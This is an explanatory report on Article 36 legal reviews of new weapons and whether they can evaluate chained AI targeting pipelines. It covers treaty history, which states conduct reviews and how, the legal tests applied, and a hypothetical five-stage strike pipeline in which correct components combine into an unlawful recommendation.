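# Legal weapons review as a template for evaluating chained AI decision pipelines

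## What are a legal weapons review and a chained AI decision pipeline?

A legal weapons review is how a state determines, before its forces use a new weapon, whether that use would break international law. The duty to conduct these reviews comes from Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the protection of victims of international armed conflicts. More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, but researchers know of far fewer that carry out reviews. The practice developed around physical objects such as bullets, mines and missiles.

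Armed forces now also connect AI systems in pipelines, in which each program's output becomes the next program's input and a person approves or rejects the final result. A pipeline can recommend an unlawful attack even if every part passed its own tests. International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs the conduct of armed conflict, applies to an attack whether a pipeline or a staff officer proposed it.

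### What Article 36 requires

Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether its use would "in some or all circumstances" breach the Protocol or "any other rule of international law" that binds that state.

The words "study, development, acquisition or adoption" cover the whole path from idea to service. In *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods*, a handbook that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published for governments, Lawand, Coupland and Herby (2006) explain when reviews should take place during procurement. A state that builds a weapon should review the concept, then the prototypes, and in any case finish before it enters into the production contract. A state that buys one should finish before it signs the purchase agreement, and it may not rely on the opinion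 of the manufacturer or of another government. Early review also saves money, because a state could otherwise spend years procuring a weapon that nobody may lawfully use. Buchan (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that a review at the study stage can be fairly light, but the duty already exists then, even where a university or a private company does the research on the state's behalf.

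"New" means new to the state reviewing the weapon. A rifle used elsewhere for decades is new to the army that buys it, but weapons a state already had in service when it ratified the Protocol are not new, according to McClelland's *The review of weapons in accordance with Article 36* (2003). McClelland conducted these reviews for the British Army's land equipment. An upgrade can make an old weapon new again if it changes what the weapon can do, but just reducing its weight does not count. Buchan applies the same test to software. A program that passively defends a state's own networks needs a fresh review once programmers modify it to pursue attackers into the enemy's networks.

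The phrase "some or all circumstances" means that a review can end in more than a simple yes or no. Poison is unlawful against any target, but most weapons are lawful against some targets and unlawful against others. For these, the reviewer can restrict how the weapon is used, and this condition of use then goes into the rules of engagement or the operating procedures. Buchan gives the example of an autonomous incendiary weapon. Because the ban on unnecessary suffering protects people and not objects, a reviewer could approve the weapon for use only against structures and empty vehicles. Reviewers judge a weapon's normal or expected use, meaning the use its makers designed it for and its owners intend. The law does not require them to work through every possible misuse, since soldiers can misuse almost anything.

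"Any other rule of international law" covers every treaty the state has joined besides the Protocol, as well as customary law, the rules that bind states because they consistently follow them and accept them as law. According to the ICRC, the reviewer first looks for a specific prohibition and turns to the general rules only if there is none. Because states have joined different treaties, two of them can review the same weapon and correctly reach opposite results. A party to the 1997 convention against anti-personnel mines must reject such a mine, while a state outside that convention may be free to deploy it under certain conditions. Buchan also includes human rights and environmental law, which matters for AI because surveillance software that gathers data on a whole city raises privacy questions that do not arise when reviewing artillery shells.

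Article 36 does not specify how to review a weapon, who does the reviewing or what evidence they need, and it does not require a state to publish the result.

### From exploding bullets to the 1977 Protocol

In 1863 the Russian military authorities invented a bullet that exploded on contact with a hard substance, chiefly to blow up ammunition wagons. By 1867 they had a version that also exploded on contact with a soft substance, such as the human body. According to a background note on the legal website lagen.nu, the Russian government did not want to use the bullet or let another country take advantage of it, so it proposed an international ban. This led to the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, whose parties renounced explosive or incendiary projectiles lighter than 400 grams in wars among themselves. The ICRC regards this as the first official renunciation of an inhumane weapon.

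The last paragraph of the Declaration is an early precursor to weapons review. In it, the parties reserved the right to reach a further understanding whenever science produced "future improvements" in armament. Governments promised to talk to each other, but none was required to check its own arsenal. Lawand and colleagues find no other treaty provision on the subject until Article 36, more than a century later.

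According to McClelland, the gap came to matter because states had tried to control conventional weapons by restricting how armies use them and by banning particular types, and both approaches had loopholes. A government could develop a weapon with capabilities that the rules on use did not anticipate, or describe a weapon's characteristics so that it fell outside the definition in a ban. Neither kind of rule could be very effective unless someone monitored what states were developing.

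During the negotiation of the Protocol, some states wanted an international body to monitor weapons. Goussac and Liivoja recount in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025) that the idea found little support, and the compromise was to require each state to review its own weapons. Sweden and the United States had already set up formal reviews in 1974. The government experts who prepared the negotiations also discussed the "automation of the battlefield", in which soldiers would play a shrinking part. The drafters therefore knew of this prospect, but the text they adopted has no special rule for it.

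### Weapons, means and methods

The Protocol uses the terms "weapon", "means" and "method" of warfare without defining them, so lawyers have had to supply definitions. A weapon is an instrument for conducting attacks, which are acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or defence. State practice extends the term to weapon systems. The Netherlands and Switzerland, for instance, consider a targeting sensor when reviewing a missile if the sensor is a critical component of the missile system.

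A means of warfare is equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to fight. McClelland's example is a mine-clearance vehicle, which does not injure anyone but opens the way for attacking troops. A method of warfare is the way forces use weapons or means, such as bombing from high altitude or, in Buchan's example, sending a swarm of AI-enabled drones against a target. The tactics of a particular unit on a particular day do not count as a method.

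McClelland treats "means" and "methods" as one category, whereas Buchan separates them, and lawyers have not settled how far software that only advises a commander falls under either. The categories matter in practice because some states review less than others. The United States, for example, reviews weapons and weapon systems but not means and methods in general.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

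Three rules of IHL do most of the work when the danger is harm to civilians.

*Distinction* requires attackers to target only military objectives and combatants. Buchan gives the example of a soldier who hears rustling in dense woodland. If she fires blindly, she probably commits an indiscriminate attack. But if she is crossing enemy territory and has intelligence reports that an ambush is planned from those trees, the same shots are probably lawful.

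*Proportionality* forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. For example, a commander must not destroy one parked supply truck if the only way to do so is to bring down the inhabited apartment block beside it.

*Precautions in attack* require the commander to do everything feasible to reduce civilian harm, even harm that would not be excessive. If a munitions factory employs civilians by day and is empty at night, and waiting has no military disadvantage, the commander should attack at night.

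All three depend on facts that nobody has when the review takes place. The woodland example depends on what the soldier knows at that moment, which no ministry lawyer can know years in advance. A reviewer therefore judges only whether forces will be able to use the weapon within these rules in foreseeable situations, and under which conditions. Lawand and colleagues describe a weapon with a very wide destructive radius, which forces could hardly use lawfully against a target in the middle of a town. The reviewer can approve it with a restriction, and the commander remains responsible for each attack.

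### Pipelines, stages and composition failures

A stage is one model, program or person in a pipeline. People count because they too receive an input (the recommendation on the screen) and produce an output (an approval or a refusal). Much of the software in military pipelines is decision-support software, which informs or recommends a decision that a human formally makes.

A composition failure is a harmful outcome of the whole pipeline that tests of the separate stages would not reveal. Each stage meets its own standard, but the combination still goes wrong. If an image classifier mistakes buses for tanks and its own test shows this, that is a component failure, even if it does great damage later in the pipeline. One way a composition failure can happen is through the accumulation of small errors. *SETA* (2026), which presents a method for tracing faults through chains of AI models, describes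 how a slight miscalibration or a small drift in the data upstream can spread until the whole system violates a safety requirement. An error that small may well be within the tolerance of the stage where it began.

A pipeline can also produce wrong outputs when every component is correct. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) analyses training labels assembled from several component predictions, and distinguishes errors in the components from errors in the rule that combines them. If the rule is invalid, perfect components still produce wrong labels, so making the components more accurate cannot fix the problem.

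Such failures have been documented in civilian software. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, analysed 150 incident reports from systems that combine several AI components and sorted them into 23 failure modes, including coordination failures, in which individually correct parts produced incorrect collective behaviour. *Well-Typed ComfyUI Cannot Go Wrong* (2026) examines a tool with which users connect image-generation components into a workflow. Its census of user reports found 753 failures caused by incompatible combinations, and in 237 of them, nearly a third, the run finished without any error message. Because users chose what to report, these figures cannot show how often workflows fail, and they may understate the share of silent failures, since people do not report failures they do not notice. A wrong picture also does far less harm than a wrong target, but a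 targeting chain can likewise run to the end without any sign that something is wrong.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three nested levels in military systems: the model, the agent that developers build around it by adding memory and tools, and the deployed system of several agents and their human operators. According to the paper, valid outputs from separate components may conflict when combined, and some behaviour appears only in the deployed system, where it is hard to attribute to any single part. Tests of a model or of one agent cannot show this system-level behaviour.

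### Where AI enters the targeting cycle

Military doctrine describes targeting as a cycle. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) condenses published NATO, US and Australian doctrine into four phases, which overlap and repeat in practice. In the first, commanders set the goals of the campaign. In the second, staff identify targets, compile lists and choose the means of attack. In the third, forces find and strike the target, and in the fourth, analysts assess the damage.

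An autonomous weapon, one that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention, operates only in the third of these phases. Decision-support software can appear in all four, although Blanchard and Bruun consider its use for setting overall goals more an aspiration than a reality so far. It is used mainly to identify targets. Programs nominate people or buildings by comparing their data with data on known targets, then rank the results. Commentators have also proposed using AI to estimate civilian harm at this stage. During the strike phase, software can track a target or suggest an available weapon, and after the strike it can help assess the damage.

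Some of these systems already form chains. Buchan, drawing on press reports, describes Israel's use in Gaza of Lavender, a program that combines data to mark suspected members of armed groups. Human analysts check the names and pass recommendations to senior intelligence officers, who decide on the targets. Other staff then choose the time, place and weapon. Israel often pairs Lavender with Where's Daddy?, a program that tracks targets to their homes. In newer designs, software does more of the work of connecting the steps. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), written for the Brazilian armed forces, describes a central program that would split an officer's request into subtasks and assign them to specialised agents. Possible tasks include assessing threats and ranking targets. In June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network,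 whose AI agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options.

In each of these cases a human formally makes the decision, but it is less certain how much judgement that person still exercises. Blanchard and Bruun warn that speed and excessive trust in automated outputs can turn the operator into a passive approver. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) argues that this risk is greater for software that nominates targets than for software that processes intelligence, because nomination lets people offload the most serious decision.

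### A pipeline of five stages

Suppose an air force uses a five-stage pipeline to propose strikes on supply depots and vehicles. Four of the stages are programs and one is an officer. Each program has passed its own test.

| Stage | Input | Output | Main rule at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection | Drone and satellite images | Locations of objects such as vehicles and buildings | Distinction |
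| 2. Identification | The detected objects | A label for each, military or civilian | Distinction |
| 3. Estimate of civilian harm | Objects with a military label, data on the surroundings | Expected number of civilian casualties | Proportionality |
| 4. Scheduling | Targets with their estimates, available aircraft and weapons | A proposed time and weapon for each strike | Precautions |
| 5. Human approval | A summary of the proposal | Approval or refusal | All three |

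Suppose the pipeline finds a depot next to an apartment block. The first two stages locate the depot and label it correctly. The third accurately estimates that a strike at ten in the morning, when most residents are out, would cause little harm. The fourth finds that no aircraft is free until eight in the evening and schedules the strike for that time, although the residents will be home by then. The officer sees a military target, a low estimate of harm and a feasible time, and approves the strike.

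Every program did what its designers specified, and repeating the four tests would reveal no fault. The error is in the link between the third and fourth stages, where a figure valid for the morning was used to justify an attack in the evening. Reviewers may disregard misuse, but no one misused the system, so that rule does not exclude the case from their review.

Article 36 refers to "a new weapon" in the singular, and its drafters had in mind things that a state designs, tests and buys as units. But according to the ICRC's guide, a reviewer cannot assess a weapon without considering how forces will use it, which leaves some room to look beyond the single object. Is that enough to evaluate a chain like this one with a procedure designed for single weapons?

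## Which states review new weapons, and who carries out the reviews?

Most states have no known procedure for reviewing any kind of weapon, including chained targeting software. More than 170 have accepted the duty in Article 36 to review new weapons, but researchers know of fewer than 20 that carry it out. In some of these, a committee of officers, engineers and doctors reviews each weapon, while in others a single military lawyer does. Some reviewers can stop a purchase and others can only advise against it.

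### How many states conduct reviews

The figure of fewer than 20, which Buchan repeats in 2026, comes from The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict* (2019), which neither lists the states nor explains the count. Gilles Giacca, a legal adviser at the ICRC, gave a similar estimate at a round table in Sanremo in September 2016, when he said that between 15 and 20 of the treaty's 174 parties were known to conduct their own reviews. His examples, as they appear in the ICRC's *Legal review of new weapons*, include the United States, which is not a party, so his estimate does not quite measure compliance with the treaty. No newer count seems to exist.

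Three sources together name 13 states that have a review procedure. *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) describes the procedures of nine, using answers to a questionnaire from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). *Field-Modified Weapons under the Law of War* (Lieber Institute, 2023) adds Australia, Canada and Denmark, and *Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (Yaron, 2016), delivered to a UN meeting, describes Israel's. Eleven of the 13 are parties to the Protocol. Any such count depends on what governments choose to disclose, so it leaves out any state that reviews its weapons in secret and includes any state with a procedure on paper, however rarely its officials use it.

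Giacca said that many other states rely on information from manufacturers or on reviews by other governments. The ICRC's guide rejects this, and a practical reason to agree is that states have different obligations and sometimes interpret the same obligation differently. *UK Weapon Reviews*, a March 2016 paper by the UK Ministry of Defence, gives this as the reason British lawyers review a weapon even if another country's forces already use it.

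Whether the remaining 150 or so parties are in breach of the treaty depends on what counts as a review. According to the ICRC, each party must at least set up a standing, formal procedure for reviewing new weapons. Buchan would accept an ad hoc committee, a single official or even a battlefield commander, provided the reviewer has the necessary legal expertise. On that reading, a party with no visible mechanism may still comply, although outsiders could not tell. Buchan nevertheless thinks many parties probably do not meet their obligation.

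### Does the duty bind states outside the Protocol?

The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol, and both use AI in targeting. The Article 36 duty to review new weapons could bind them only if it were also part of customary law.

A practice becomes a customary rule only if states both follow it and accept it as law, and that acceptance is difficult to prove here. A party that reviews its weapons may just be obeying the treaty. *Identifying Customary LOAC in Practice* (Open Legal Blog Archive, 2023) points out that obeying a treaty does not show that a state also accepts the rule as custom. The best evidence would come from states outside the treaty, but that evidence shrinks as more states join, a problem lawyers call the Baxter paradox.

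International courts have sometimes avoided the paradox by treating very wide membership of a treaty as in itself evidence of custom. The argument is stronger if several successive treaties contain the same rule. Buchan counts the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 as an earlier treaty with a duty to review, which seems generous, since its parties promised only to consult each other about future inventions. Buchan also sees two problems with applying this approach to Article 36. Most parties do not appear to do what the article requires, and the practice of non-parties, to which courts give particular weight, does not support a legal duty.

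Only two non-parties, the United States and Israel, are known to conduct reviews. According to the Lieber Institute, the United States told SIPRI that it considers reviews a best practice for implementing the law on weapons, but that customary law does not require them. Yaron, speaking for Israel in April 2016, said that Article 36 did not bind the country but that reviews were the best way for a state to ensure it used only lawful weapons. Binding Israeli army directives require reviews, but the government has not acknowledged a duty to other states under customary law to conduct them.

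Scholars disagree about whether customary law requires states to review new weapons. Some find a customary duty that is narrower than Article 36, while others, including Natalia Jevglevskaja, find too little evidence for a duty. The sceptics have the better case, because fewer than 20 states are known to conduct reviews and most of those are required to by treaty. The two exceptions are the United States, which denies that custom requires reviews, and Israel, which has not said that it does.

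Another argument for a duty to review new weapons rests on Article 1 of all four Geneva Conventions of 1949, so it does not depend on Article 36. Article 1 requires states to "respect and ensure respect" for the Conventions, and the ICRC said in 2019 that the duty to review also follows from this. *Legal review of cyber weapons, means and methods of warfare*, from the CCDCOE, NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia, includes the same argument. Buchan agrees, reasoning that a state cannot keep unlawful weapons out of its forces' hands without checking them first. But the resulting duty is narrower than the one in Article 36, because it applies before a weapon reaches the battlefield but not during study or development, and it covers only IHL. For example, a state not bound by Article 36 would have to check finished targeting software against the rule of distinction, but would not have to review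 the early design or the privacy questions that human rights law raises. A government could also reply that Article 1 leaves it free to choose how to ensure respect, and that ordinary legal advice to commanders is enough.

### Committees and individual lawyers

Each state has its own review arrangement, and the table shows ten of them. The information comes from Boulanin and Verbruggen's 2017 compendium, except for Australia, whose reviewer the Lieber Institute named in 2023. A dash marks a point that neither source covers.

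| State | Who reviews | Expertise | Force of the result | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Standing commission of six | Law, operations, weapons treaties, research, medicine | Advisory, usually followed | As early as possible in a study, development or purchase |
| Germany | Standing steering group in the ministry | Law, policy, equipment, planning, operations | Binding unless overruled | Earliest possible stage, in phases for complex projects |
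| Netherlands | Standing commission and working group | Law, policy, equipment, medicine, armed services | Commission advises, minister's decision binds the forces | When a service asks to buy or introduce a weapon |
| New Zealand | Director of Defence Legal Services | Law, with other experts as needed | Binding | As soon as the forces consider a weapon |
| Norway | Standing committee under the Chief of Defence | Law, operations, training, logistics, research | Advisory, with significant weight | Usually the concept or study phase |
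| Sweden | Independent delegation | Law, arms technology, medicine, military | Advisory, open to appeal | On request, preferably early |
| Switzerland | Law of Armed Conflict Section of the ministry | Law, with other experts as needed | No purchase without a positive finding | From the first specifications to the purchase decision |
| United Kingdom | Military lawyers at a defence think tank | Law, with other experts as needed | Formal legal advice | Funding decision, purchase decision, entry into service |
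| United States | Authorised lawyers in each service | Law, with other experts as needed | Legal opinion, no purchase unless legal requirements are met | No fixed stage, but before purchase |
| Australia | Director General of Australian Defence Force Legal Services | — | — | — |

More recent sources support some of these entries. In *Autonomous Weapons*, a written answer to Parliament on behalf of the British government, Goldie (2022) confirmed that military lawyers at the same think tank still carried out the reviews. The US services have reissued their regulations since the compendium appeared, but as of 2023 responsibility remained at the same level, with the Judge Advocates General, their most senior lawyers, or people they designate. The other seven entries from 2017 may be out of date.

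More independent review bodies do not have more power. The Swedish delegation is the most independent body in the table, because the government appoints its members but it is not part of the government. Yet it cannot issue a binding decision, and the authority that asked for the review can appeal to the government against the result. The Chief of Defence chairs the Dutch commission, so the head of the forces that want a weapon also leads the body that reviews it. The commission's advice becomes binding once the defence minister approves it. In New Zealand, one senior lawyer can block a weapon, and there is no appeal procedure.

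An advisory result can still influence a state's decision, because a state that ignores it risks using a weapon its own experts consider unlawful. Goussac and Liivoja, writing for the Lieber Institute in 2025, describe a review as legal advice within a decision that also draws on technical, strategic and ethical advice. In their view, a finding that the weapon's normal use is unlawful should override everything else, but after a favourable finding the decision-maker may still refuse the weapon for other reasons.

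Few weapons are unlawful in every circumstance, so who can impose conditions on a weapon's use often matters more than who can reject it. In the Netherlands, conditions go into operating instructions or into directives from the Chief of Defence, which bind all the forces. According to Yaron, the Israeli reviewer also orders the army to include any restrictions in its operational directives. A US reviewer generally can only recommend measures such as training or rules of engagement, which other officials issue through separate procedures. An American reviewer who wanted a pipeline's estimates of civilian harm to expire after an hour, for example, would depend on someone else to put that condition into force.

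The committees' membership also reflects the weapons that states had in mind when they set up their reviews. Belgium and the Netherlands give a doctor a permanent seat, which makes sense if the main question is what a projectile does to the human body. Boulanin and Verbruggen mention no permanent seat for a software specialist in any of the nine states. Most of the reviewers can call in outside experts, and the US services may consult software developers and engineers, but reviewers must first recognize that a weapon raises a software question.

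In addition to the legal review, the United States required a policy review of some autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to reduce the probability of failures that could lead to unintended attacks. Under a 2012 directive that was in force when the compendium appeared, two under secretaries of defence and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had to approve these weapons before formal development and again before they entered service.

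Lawyers also disagree about how senior a reviewer must be. W. Hays Parks, who reviewed weapons for the US Army from 1979 to 2003, concluded from the negotiating history of Article 36 that the task belongs to the national government, for example the defence ministry. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential study of the law on cyber operations, reports that most of its experts thought advice from a legal adviser at the relevant level of command was enough for cyber capabilities.

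The war in Ukraine shows why governments might want to delegate. Ukrainian units have converted commercial drones to drop grenades and shared the designs in chat groups, sometimes with little oversight. As a compromise, the Lieber Institute proposes that a legal adviser in the field first check whether a modification significantly changes the weapon's mission, purpose or performance, and send it to the national reviewer only if it does. This could also suit software that soldiers adapt near the front. But Buchan doubts that commanders and their legal advisers will always have the technical knowledge to judge an AI system, or access to people who have it.

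### The British procedure, from funding to service

In the United Kingdom, the reviewers belong to the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre (DCDC), the defence think tank in the table. When the Ministry of Defence described the process in 2016, the centre's legal branch had one lawyer each from the navy, army and air force, who normally served for three years. The centre is outside any single service's chain of command, so its lawyers do not answer to the admirals or generals who want the weapon.

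When a new technology comes up, the centre nominates one lawyer to follow its development and lead the review. This lawyer stays in contact with the procurement team, which must hand over relevant documents and trial results as soon as they become available. There are three main points at which a review takes place:

1. At *Initial Gate*, the ministry decides whether to commit money to developing a capability.
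2. At *Main Gate*, it decides whether to commit fully to buying a particular weapon or piece of equipment.
3. When the finished equipment enters service, the lawyers review it again.

The lead lawyer sends a draft to the procurement team, mainly to confirm that the lawyer has understood the technology correctly and completely. A second lawyer then checks the draft, and both lawyers sign the final advice. Its footnotes list the documents that support the conclusions. The advice may also contain limits on how forces use the weapon.

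If the lawyers conclude that a piece of equipment does not need a review, they record that decision in a "non-review". A new tactical radio might get one. They also consider whether the equipment changes the performance of a vehicle, aircraft or related system so much that the other system needs a new review. The same question is valuable for a pipeline. In the earlier example of the depot, the scheduling program might have looked as harmless as a radio, but it moved the strike to the evening, which made an accurate estimate of civilian harm misleading. A lawyer who asked how the scheduler affected the rest of the pipeline might have noticed this.

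If the armed forces need a weapon urgently because of events on the battlefield, the lawyers can give their review orally and write it up later. Other states have similar arrangements. Belgium, for instance, lets legal advisers assess a weapon when the commission cannot meet in time, as may happen when troops abroad need to use another country's ammunition. Parks knew of no backlog or delay caused by the US procedure, but he ran part of it, and his judgement predates modern AI.

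The British milestones all belong to procurement projects, which is a problem for pipelines. Suppose the air force in the five-stage example bought its four programs separately and connected them later. Each program would have passed its own milestones, but there might be no funding decision or purchase to prompt a review of the connection. The British rules partly address this by requiring a further review whenever a system's use or capability changes, but somebody must still recognise the connection as such a change and tell the lawyers.

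In December 2023 a House of Lords committee called on the UK government to demonstrate that it had an effective system for reviewing AI-enabled autonomous weapons, with thresholds that would trigger a new review when a weapon's behaviour changed after deployment. The Ministry of Defence's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024) describes the existing legal and safety regimes as robust and effective, but says the ministry was assessing how they might need to evolve for AI. The committee was concerned with single weapons that continue to learn, but a pipeline's behaviour can also change after deployment whenever a supplier updates one of its models.

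### How many reviews, and with what results

Governments publish very little about how many reviews they complete or what they conclude. As of 2017, the Swedish delegation conducted about two or three reviews a year, according to Boulanin and Verbruggen. The Norwegian committee had to meet at least twice a year, but that requirement doesn't show how many weapons it examined.

By 2017, the Dutch commission had approved very few weapons or types of ammunition without conditions. It had reviewed a method of warfare only once, because the ministry usually examines long-term doctrine through a different process and leaves tactical decisions to the legal advisers who accompany the troops. The commission can revisit its earlier conclusions. It extensively modified one opinion in 2015, and it sometimes makes a later review a condition of approval.

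A complete list of Dutch rejections would still understate the influence of the reviews, because officials tell the service early when the outcome looks negative so that it can withdraw the request or propose another weapon. In Sweden, the delegation encourages the authority to change the design or limit the use of a weapon that does not meet the legal requirements. Many problems may therefore be dealt with before anyone records a refusal. However, a low rejection rate would be equally consistent with reviewers approving almost anything, and the published figures are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

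Sweden's two or three reviews a year may be enough for a country that buys few new types of weapon, but software creates a different workload. Goussac and Liivoja write for the Lieber Institute that AI systems need changes over time to stay safe and effective, and that acquiring some of them is more like buying a service than buying goods. If each of the four programs in the example pipeline had one significant update every three months, someone would have to decide at least 16 times a year whether a new review was necessary.

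## What do the reviewers examine, and what gets tested?

Reviewers ask whether a specific rule bans the weapon, whether it causes needless injury, whether it is indiscriminate by nature and whether special restrictions apply. They rely mostly on files that manufacturers and procurement teams compile. Engineers run the tests. The law does not specify how often a weapon may hit the wrong target. Most weapons pass review, usually with conditions on how forces may use them.

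### The legal questions

Norway's committee first checks whether a specific prohibition covers the weapon, as the ICRC also recommends. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, the committee's examples include cluster munitions, expanding ammunition, anti-personnel mines and chemical weapons. These are all physical objects. A program that labels vehicles in drone images fits none of these categories, so it would pass this check.

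Reviewers next ask whether the weapon causes superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. Under this rule, an army may kill or wound enemy soldiers but may not injure them in ways that bring no military benefit. For example, a shell that scatters glass splinters disables a soldier no more effectively than one that scatters steel, but surgeons cannot find the glass on an X-ray. Software does not wound anyone directly, so in a targeting pipeline this question applies to the bomb that the aircraft drops.

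A weapon is inherently indiscriminate if forces cannot direct it at a specific military target or cannot limit its effects as the law requires. Germany's V-2 rocket could hit London in 1944, but nobody could aim it at a particular factory there. Of the questions reviewers ask, whether a weapon is inherently indiscriminate comes closest to addressing the danger from faulty targeting software, but they interpret it narrowly. The United States does not generally treat targeting issues as decisive for a weapon's legality, because they often depend on facts unknown until a particular operation.

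If these questions don't rule out the weapon, the reviewer looks for restrictions specific to its type. Some mines, for instance, are lawful only if forces follow detailed rules that protect civilians. An American reviewer then compares those restrictions with the weapon's planned use.

Some states consider additional factors. Norway considers whether a weapon may cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment, and whether Norway's allies have different legal obligations that could make it hard to fight together. Belgium looks at what a weapon leaves behind, such as toxic waste or unexploded devices. New Zealand may consider effects on particular groups, for example whether a less-lethal weapon might injure a foetus while leaving adults unharmed.

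States also differ on whether to anticipate new law. Belgium applies only the rules that exist at the time of the review, while Norway also considers rules it expects to be bound by soon. This difference could affect AI in particular, since states have debated rules on autonomous weapons at the United Nations for years.

### Why most weapons pass

Most weapons pass because the legal standard is easy to meet. Germany requires a "sufficiently broad range of meaningful operational scenarios" in which its forces could use the weapon lawfully, and almost any weapon an army would want to buy meets this standard. The German steering group can therefore settle a case on legal grounds alone only rarely, such as when an absolute ban applies. Otherwise, its review provides criteria for the decision to buy or a basis for rules on how to use the weapon.

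That is why reviews usually result in a set of conditions. If a weapon is dangerous at short range or in confined spaces, the Belgian commission recommends that the forces write their doctrine and train their soldiers accordingly. The Dutch commission usually responds in the same way to concerns about a weapon's targeting.

A condition works only if the people using the weapon can tell when it applies. A soldier can usually judge whether a target is too close. In the depot example from the first section, a reviewer might require the air force to discard an estimate of civilian harm if the strike time changes. But the officer saw only a summary of the proposal. Unless that summary included the hour used in the program's estimate, the officer could not have followed the condition.

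### Why there is no legal error rate

IHL does not specify what share of attacks may hit civilians by mistake, or how accurate a sensor must be. A good reason not to set a single figure is that the same accuracy can have very different consequences in different places.

Suppose an identification program labels 99 per cent of military objects and 99 per cent of civilian objects correctly. In an area with 100 military and 9,900 civilian objects, it labels 99 military objects correctly but also labels 99 civilian objects as military, so half of its military labels are wrong. In an area with 5,000 objects of each kind, only one military label in a hundred would be wrong. To judge how dangerous the program is, a lawyer therefore needs to know where forces will use it and who checks its labels, as well as how accurate it is.

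Governments can set their own limits as a matter of policy. A 2008 US policy would have allowed cluster munitions to be used after 2018 only if no more than 1 per cent of their small bombs failed to explode. Under that limit, a weapon that releases 600 small bombs could leave up to six unexploded on the ground. The Pentagon dropped the deadline in November 2017, although the law had not changed.

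### Files, trials and surrogates

Seven of the states in Boulanin and Verbruggen's 2017 compendium described the evidence their reviewers use.

| State | What the reviewers receive | Who tests the weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Manufacturer's technical description and information from the head of the programme | The commission may run tests or use other states' results |
| Germany | Technical description, including effects, reliability and remaining risks, plus medical and environmental assessments | The procurement process includes tests throughout, under a project team |
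| Netherlands | Manufacturer's specifications, which the reviewers compare at least with open sources | The armed service, the manufacturer or an outside institute |
| New Zealand | Open and classified information, published studies, test results | Mainly the team developing or buying the weapon |
| Sweden | Documents from the authority that requests the review | That authority must make sure the tests take place |
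| Switzerland | Manufacturer's documents | The state runs its own tests if necessary |
| United Kingdom | Documents from the manufacturer and the armed forces | The ministry may add independent tests |

In most of these states, much of the evidence comes from the company selling the weapon or the organisation that wants to buy it. This is practical because they have the prototypes, firing ranges and engineers, but it also means that people with a stake in the weapon often decide what to measure.

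Reviewers have some ways to guard against this. The Swedish delegation can demand more information if it considers test results unscientific or hard to interpret. The Dutch commission never accepts a manufacturer's assurance that a weapon is lawful, and its trust in the technical data depends partly on past experience with the company. If the commission cannot run a specialised test, it can set the requirements and have the manufacturer run it, or turn to a body such as TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied research. The trial data that British lawyers receive include live-firing results and computer modelling, according to the UK Ministry of Defence, so the lawyers do not have to rely on a summary.

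Belgium's review of less-lethal projectiles shows how a measurement can lead directly to a condition of use. Engineers at the country's Royal Military Academy fired projectiles at targets that imitate the human body (surrogates) and used computer models to simulate the impact. The commission used these studies to work out how forces could use the weapons lawfully, and recommended guidelines for users that included safety distances.

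A surrogate for the human body is useful because the body's relevant properties vary within limits that engineers can measure. To test a targeting pipeline, a surrogate would have to imitate a whole situation, including the neighbourhood, the enemy's attempts at deception and the officer reading the screen. Engineers can simulate many such situations, but showing that they have covered the ones that matter is much harder.

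### Is reliability a legal question?

The Dutch commission does not usually treat reliability as part of the legal review, although it can consider reliability data if someone provides them. It reasons that the procurement process already examines reliability closely, because soldiers' safety depends on it and tight budgets leave little room for bad purchases. Germany, by contrast, normally asks for a statement on reliability in the file.

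The Dutch division of labour makes sense for a rifle. A jam mainly endangers the soldier holding it, so the buyer has a strong reason to demand a rifle that works. When an identification program fails, it may label a bus as a troop carrier, and the people harmed are those on the bus. The program's reliability so largely determines whether forces can distinguish soldiers from civilians that it becomes a legal question.

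Procurement officials may also measure reliability in a way that hides this problem. A program that finds nearly every enemy vehicle could score well even if it also labels many civilian vehicles as military, depending on how the officials weigh the two kinds of error. The Dutch rules allow the commission to raise concerns about targeting, so it could ask for the rate of false military labels. However, it would have to recognise that this rate, which procurement staff regard as a measure of quality, is also evidence about distinction.

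### A review from question to conclusion

Few complete reviews are public, but one exception is *Sniper Use of Open-Tip Ammunition*, a memorandum that the US Army reviewer W. Hays Parks wrote in October 1990. It covered the Sierra MatchKing, a bullet with a small opening in its tip. The opening made it resemble a hollow-point bullet, which expands in the body and causes larger wounds.

Parks first identified the rules, starting with the ban on unnecessary suffering in the Hague Regulations of 1907, which bound the United States. The United States had not joined the Hague Declaration of 1899, which bans bullets that expand or flatten easily in the human body, but American officials had said that US forces would follow its terms as far as these served the purpose of the 1907 ban. So Parks had to establish whether the bullet fit the Declaration's description and whether it would cause suffering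 that no military need could justify.

He then looked at the purpose of the design. The manufacturer had developed the bullet for target competitions. It formed the metal jacket around the lead core from the base towards the tip, which left the small opening at the front. Ordinary military bullets have the opening at the base. The MatchKing was designed for accuracy at long range, and the opening was not meant to make it expand.

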